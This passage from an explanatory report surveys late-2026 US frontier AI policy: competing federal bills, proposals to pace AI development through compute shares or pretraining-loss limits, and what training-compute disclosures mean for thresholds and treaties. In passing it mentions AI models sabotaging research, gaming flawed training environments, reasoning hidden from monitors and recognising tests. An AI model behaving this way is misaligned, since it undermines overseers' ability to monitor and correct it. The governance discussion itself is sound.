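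Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put a similar idea into a draft bill in June. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim doubted that it would pass, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its first version would have permanently overridden state laws and put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of enforcement, with no role for CAISI. Mowshowitz worried that nobody could enforce the law if that official chose not to.

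By early December Congress had three major proposals before it, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Two of them are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. None of the three is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would now override stronger state laws.

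| Proposal | Who would judge a model? | Where would the standard come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | A classified government process, limited to cyber abilities |
| Industry standards body | The body's own testers | Probably the companies that create it |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluators working inside companies, with a federal regulator above them | Mainly the companies' own frameworks, since the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
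| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, before release | In practice, the regulator's decisions about what to approve |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | The regulator, and courts when a model harms someone |

The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require the least new science because officials could start with companies' existing frameworks, but it would also leave companies with the most influence over what counts as safe. The MONITOR Act would move that decision to the government. Its regulator would then have to answer the question that officials could not answer in June, while every new frontier model waited for approval.

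The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company whose agents attacked a website during a test could owe damages even if it had broken no specific rule. Courts could therefore develop part of the standard from real cases, but only after someone has been harmed, and a lawsuit can take years. Most of the bill's other measures would not start for 18 months, which a regulator could use to develop tests, although Ball had warned in June that a standard written that week might be irrelevant by September.

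## July to December 2026: Measuring and slowing the frontier

Executive Order 14409 applied to models that were nearly ready for release. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies used *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the American government to consider how fast anyone should build new ones. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could learn to understand or control them. Governments and companies might want more time, they wrote, but the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

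Many of the signers ran the research themselves, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They could design a measure of progress, but they could not make a competitor respect a limit, and each company was under pressure not to slow down alone. Only a government can bind every company in a country or negotiate with other countries. Dafoe had asked technical researchers in 2018 for the facts that governance needed, and eight years later technical staff were asking policymakers for help. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

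### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, responded in about a week with *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group disagreed with the signers on one point. It thought the government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation, though better tools would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. The two views are compatible because a blunt halt takes much less measurement than a controlled slowdown.

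Their simplest option was for the government to temporarily ban companies from improving their frontier models, including the ones they use only internally. It could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their compute to run finished models for customers.

A looser version would let some research continue. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so they would have little reason to use that compute for discoveries that rivals could copy. Auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research.

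Alternatively, companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least, perhaps, nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which the models doing the research were capable enough to sabotage it or pass their own goals on to their successors.

Lifland and colleagues thought the best system would regulate risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company posed, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). Assessors would need to estimate such risks reliably, which no evaluator could do in 2026. Lifland and colleagues conceded that the estimates would be subjective, which would make the system easier for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse.

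An obvious objection to limits on American companies is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues replied that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Their argument is more convincing for companies that copy than for those that make their own discoveries.

### Limiting the share of compute

In November two members of the group, Dean and Larsen (2026), proposed a way to measure what a company does with its chips in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would keep a database of all its computing work, recording the hours of chip time, the type of chip, who ran each job and what it was for. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, so an hour on a chip that did twice as much work as an H100 would count as two.

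The company would then use AI and human reviewers to divide the work into capabilities research and everything else. Anything that helped make models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made them safer. Dean and Larsen admitted that they could not define the boundary precisely.

In their example, a company under no limit spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Another 2% serves customers, but the company later trains on those conversations, so the capabilities share comes to 66%. The rest goes to idle chips (7%), programs that check for misuse (4%) and other research (4%). Under a limit, the capabilities share would fall to 20% and the share for serving customers would rise to 51%.

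Limiting the share of compute that the company spends on capabilities research does not cap the total amount. If the company tripled its chips while keeping to 20%, it would do almost as much capabilities research as it did before the limit. The government would have to keep lowering the limit or, as Lifland and colleagues had suggested, adjust it according to how capable the models were becoming.

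Each company would publish its figures regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Each report would include an estimate of its error rate and describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen wanted companies to include these reports first in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in documents that carry heavier liability, such as financial disclosures.

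Anthropic had already tried a small part of this. In September it published measurements of its own research, including an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July. In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capabilities research is also about 6% of all research compute (4 ÷ 68), though the two categories may not match. With regular audited reports, readers could see whether safety work's share was rising and compare companies.

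### Pretraining loss as a limit

Five days after Dean and Larsen published their plan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed limiting the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their progress. They would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

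To calculate the loss, engineers give the model text that it did not train on. At each step they record the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and they average over n tokens:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity, the term in Pachocki's title, is eᴸ, where L is the loss, so the two rise and fall together.

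OpenAI tested its models on code from its own software. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68.

The loss had also begun to fall about seven times as fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted one line to OpenAI's data up to February 2026 and another to the data after it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 on the second. OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate. At the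 newer rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, instead of almost a year and a half at the older rate. Companies that wanted to stop at 0.70 would therefore have to agree quickly.

The acceleration could partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledged using a small set of test data. Anthropic's figures, published two weeks later, make this explanation less likely. Anthropic measured loss on different data and in different units, but its curve also steepened in 2026. Its loss fell by 0.034 in the two years to February 2025 and, if an unreleased model is included, by 0.025 in seven months of 2026.

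A loss limit has some of the advantages that drew governments to compute thresholds. Loss is a single number, and developers can use scaling laws to predict it fairly well before training starts. It also reflects what a model can do more closely than compute does, because a better algorithm lowers it even when compute stays the same. Benchmarks stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, but loss can keep falling. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage in which some dangerous behavior may first appear.

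Pachocki named four difficulties with the idea: companies cannot easily compare their scores, a given loss does not correspond to any particular danger, the measure misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered the comparison problem solvable, since an outside body could give every company the same test text. They were more worried about cheating. A company could train a capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its measured loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice this, but might miss a subtler version.

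They also worried that companies could keep discovering better algorithms during the limit without using them in large training runs, then make much of the delayed progress at once when it ended. The compute-share plan has a similar weakness, because a company could switch its chips back to capabilities research. Larsen and colleagues still supported the loss limit, reasoning that a delay is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. They thought it would work better if companies also limited their research on training algorithms.

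### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, who had helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws at OpenAI, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own figures, but he thought loss had three drawbacks as a limit.

The loss does not change when a model improves through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reported these figures:

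| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's, but the pattern is the same at both companies. The three Claude models had almost equal losses, yet the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

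In another example from Anthropic's newer figures, an unreleased model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4).

This drawback is real, and Pachocki had acknowledged it. Larsen and colleagues thought developers might be able to build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models through later training alone. A loss limit would not prevent that, but it could still slow progress if better pretrained models make later training more productive.

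Kaplan's second objection was that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. They could, for example, change how they finish pretraining or train the model on a different kind of prediction. Reinforcement learning could still produce an equally good product, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. To lower a model's capability score, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests.

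This argument is weaker for models that companies don't release, because a company could test them with poor prompts and report a low score without losing sales. These models are also the most likely to speed up AI research. A capability limit would therefore need independent testers inside the company too.

The third objection was that a limit on pretraining might make AI less safe, because companies would have a reason to pretrain smaller models and rely on much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

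Kaplan supported this with audit results for four models that had gone through the same later training. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. On a scale of misaligned behavior where lower is better, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

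These results also leave out the comparison that matters most for a limit, because the four models differed in pretraining, not in how heavily Anthropic had used reinforcement learning. Testing Kaplan's claim would require two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and the other with weaker pretraining and more reinforcement learning. His best evidence for the danger is that some recent alignment failures came from faulty practice environments.

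OpenAI was more worried about the opposite risk, because a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI had found that the range of tasks its models could do this way grew as the loss fell, and Kaplan conceded that a recent Claude model had become better at controlling its written reasoning. He replied that developers could also use stronger models as monitors. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree that companies need to be able to slow down. They disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous, and neither has published evidence that settles the question.

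### What Kaplan would measure instead

Mowshowitz had complained on November 30 that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan now made a concrete proposal to keep loss as an early warning and add a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check the results inside each company, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit such evaluators.

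The speed of AI research may be the hardest of these to measure. Anthropic's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credited AI's help with the company's research. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores had accelerated by a similar amount in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. OpenAI had begun using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models then. If Anthropic adopted the method later, the acceleration in its scores is weak evidence of AI-driven research. METR's October assessment might have helped outsiders decide between these explanations, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

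Kaplan also took up Amodei's suggestion that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Lifland and colleagues had proposed a similar delay of perhaps nine months. A few days would give evaluators time to test the model but would hardly slow research. On November 30 Amodei also announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and use the time for security and alignment research.

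None of this yet binds a competitor. According to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), Anthropic said it had discussed the pace of frontier model development with OpenAI. By early December, however, the two companies had not announced a common limit, and Pachocki had not said who would judge whether a company had crossed one. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) thought that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserved at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

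### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had also worked on the scaling-laws paper, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. Outsiders had usually overestimated the training compute. McCandlish clarified that the disclosed figure included reinforcement learning.

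Better algorithms explain much of the gap. Kaplan wrote that they had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He thought a company might stay at the frontier without slowing its research or ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

Suppose better algorithms make training six times as efficient every year. The number of years until a given capability takes one-tenth as much compute is:

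t = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3

A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 would then take 10²⁵ by the spring of 2028. Lowering the Californian threshold to the European one would give legislators about 16 more months. If a new law took 18 months to come into effect, a threshold chosen at the start would be nearly 15 times too high by the end. These estimates depend on the rate of efficiency gains, which is hard to measure. Under the older estimate that training efficiency doubled every nine months, the tenfold reduction would take about two and a half years.

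California's SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic. "Most" leaves room for larger models, and a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP makes a company a frontier developer. The forum user Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, guessed that the Mythos and Fable models had exceeded the threshold and that some of the older Opus models had not. But a company that always stayed below the threshold could avoid SB 53 completely, however capable its models were. Europe is better placed to regulate such a company because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

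### What it does to treaties

The disclosure also affects international agreements that inspectors would verify by monitoring chips. By Clark's 2024 estimate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 34.7 million H100-hours, or about 16,000 chips for 90 days. A capability that takes a tenth as much compute needs about 1,600 chips for the same time. Inspectors would have to find much smaller data centers, and many more organizations could afford one.

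*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, would have countries publish their algorithmic discoveries, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. The forum user backslashN argued that if smaller, unwatched groups are enough, publication would help secret projects. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as the plan's designers had assumed.

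Nesov thought the damage depended on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, both of which are guesses, a secret project would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5 and more to match Fable 5.2.

Chips also limit more than the final training run. Kaplan described compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it to run experiments and create training data. Inspectors who restrict a country's total chip supply can therefore slow the search for better algorithms. They will have less effect on a project whose developers steal those algorithms or read them in a published paper, since those developers can skip the experiments. The compute-share plan would still work for companies that open their records to auditors, because it counts all their chip time instead of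 the size of any one run, but auditors could not use it to find a company that nobody knows about.

### The argument over 10²⁵

In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill but said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", 24/7 Wall St. reported.

Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Amodei appealed for a federal law. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. If that figure is right, the bill would regulate developers far behind the leaders, and smaller ones would struggle to pay for safeguards that a large company could easily afford.

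Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that most of its models that year had used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure. He could still be right about the largest models. Nesov guessed that the run Anthropic had just postponed might use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But models can be at the frontier without using close to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a threshold near that level would have excluded most of the year's Claude models, including some that set records.

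His point about cost still holds after the correction. Kumar and Manning had forecast about 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026 and only 24 above 10²⁶. A lower threshold covers efficient frontier models along with dozens of less capable ones, and compute alone cannot distinguish the two groups. A federal bill could combine the lower threshold with a revenue test like the one in SB 53, but it would then exempt a small company with a very capable model.

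### Who knew the figures

By the time they finished training each model, Anthropic's engineers knew how much compute it had used. The company's policy staff may have known at least roughly by June, when Anthropic began asking for a lower threshold. European officials may also have had some information, because developers must notify the Commission about any model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Californian officials had no similar right to the figures for models below 10²⁶ operations, though they needed those figures to judge whether SB 53 still covered the frontier. Members of Congress needed them to weigh Anthropic's draft against Sacks's objection, and treaty designers needed them to decide how small a data center inspectors should look for. For most of 2026, all three groups had to rely on outside estimates that were often too high.

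Competition is the most likely reason for the delay. Rivals can use a compute figure to judge how efficient a company has become. Pachocki acknowledged a similar drawback when he published OpenAI's losses, writing that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic may also have had a safety reason, since news that a frontier model takes less compute could encourage more developers to try to build one. It had given that kind of reason for its redactions in METR's report. Anthropic has not explained the timing, so neither motive is certain.

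The people who had the figures were not free to share them, so more meetings between researchers and officials would not have solved this. A law could have required large developers to confidentially report the compute for every major model, whether or not it crossed the threshold. Officials would then have learned that the threshold was missing frontier models, without competitors finding out which ones. Even after December 4, California still has to work out which Claude models its law covers, because Anthropic said only "most".
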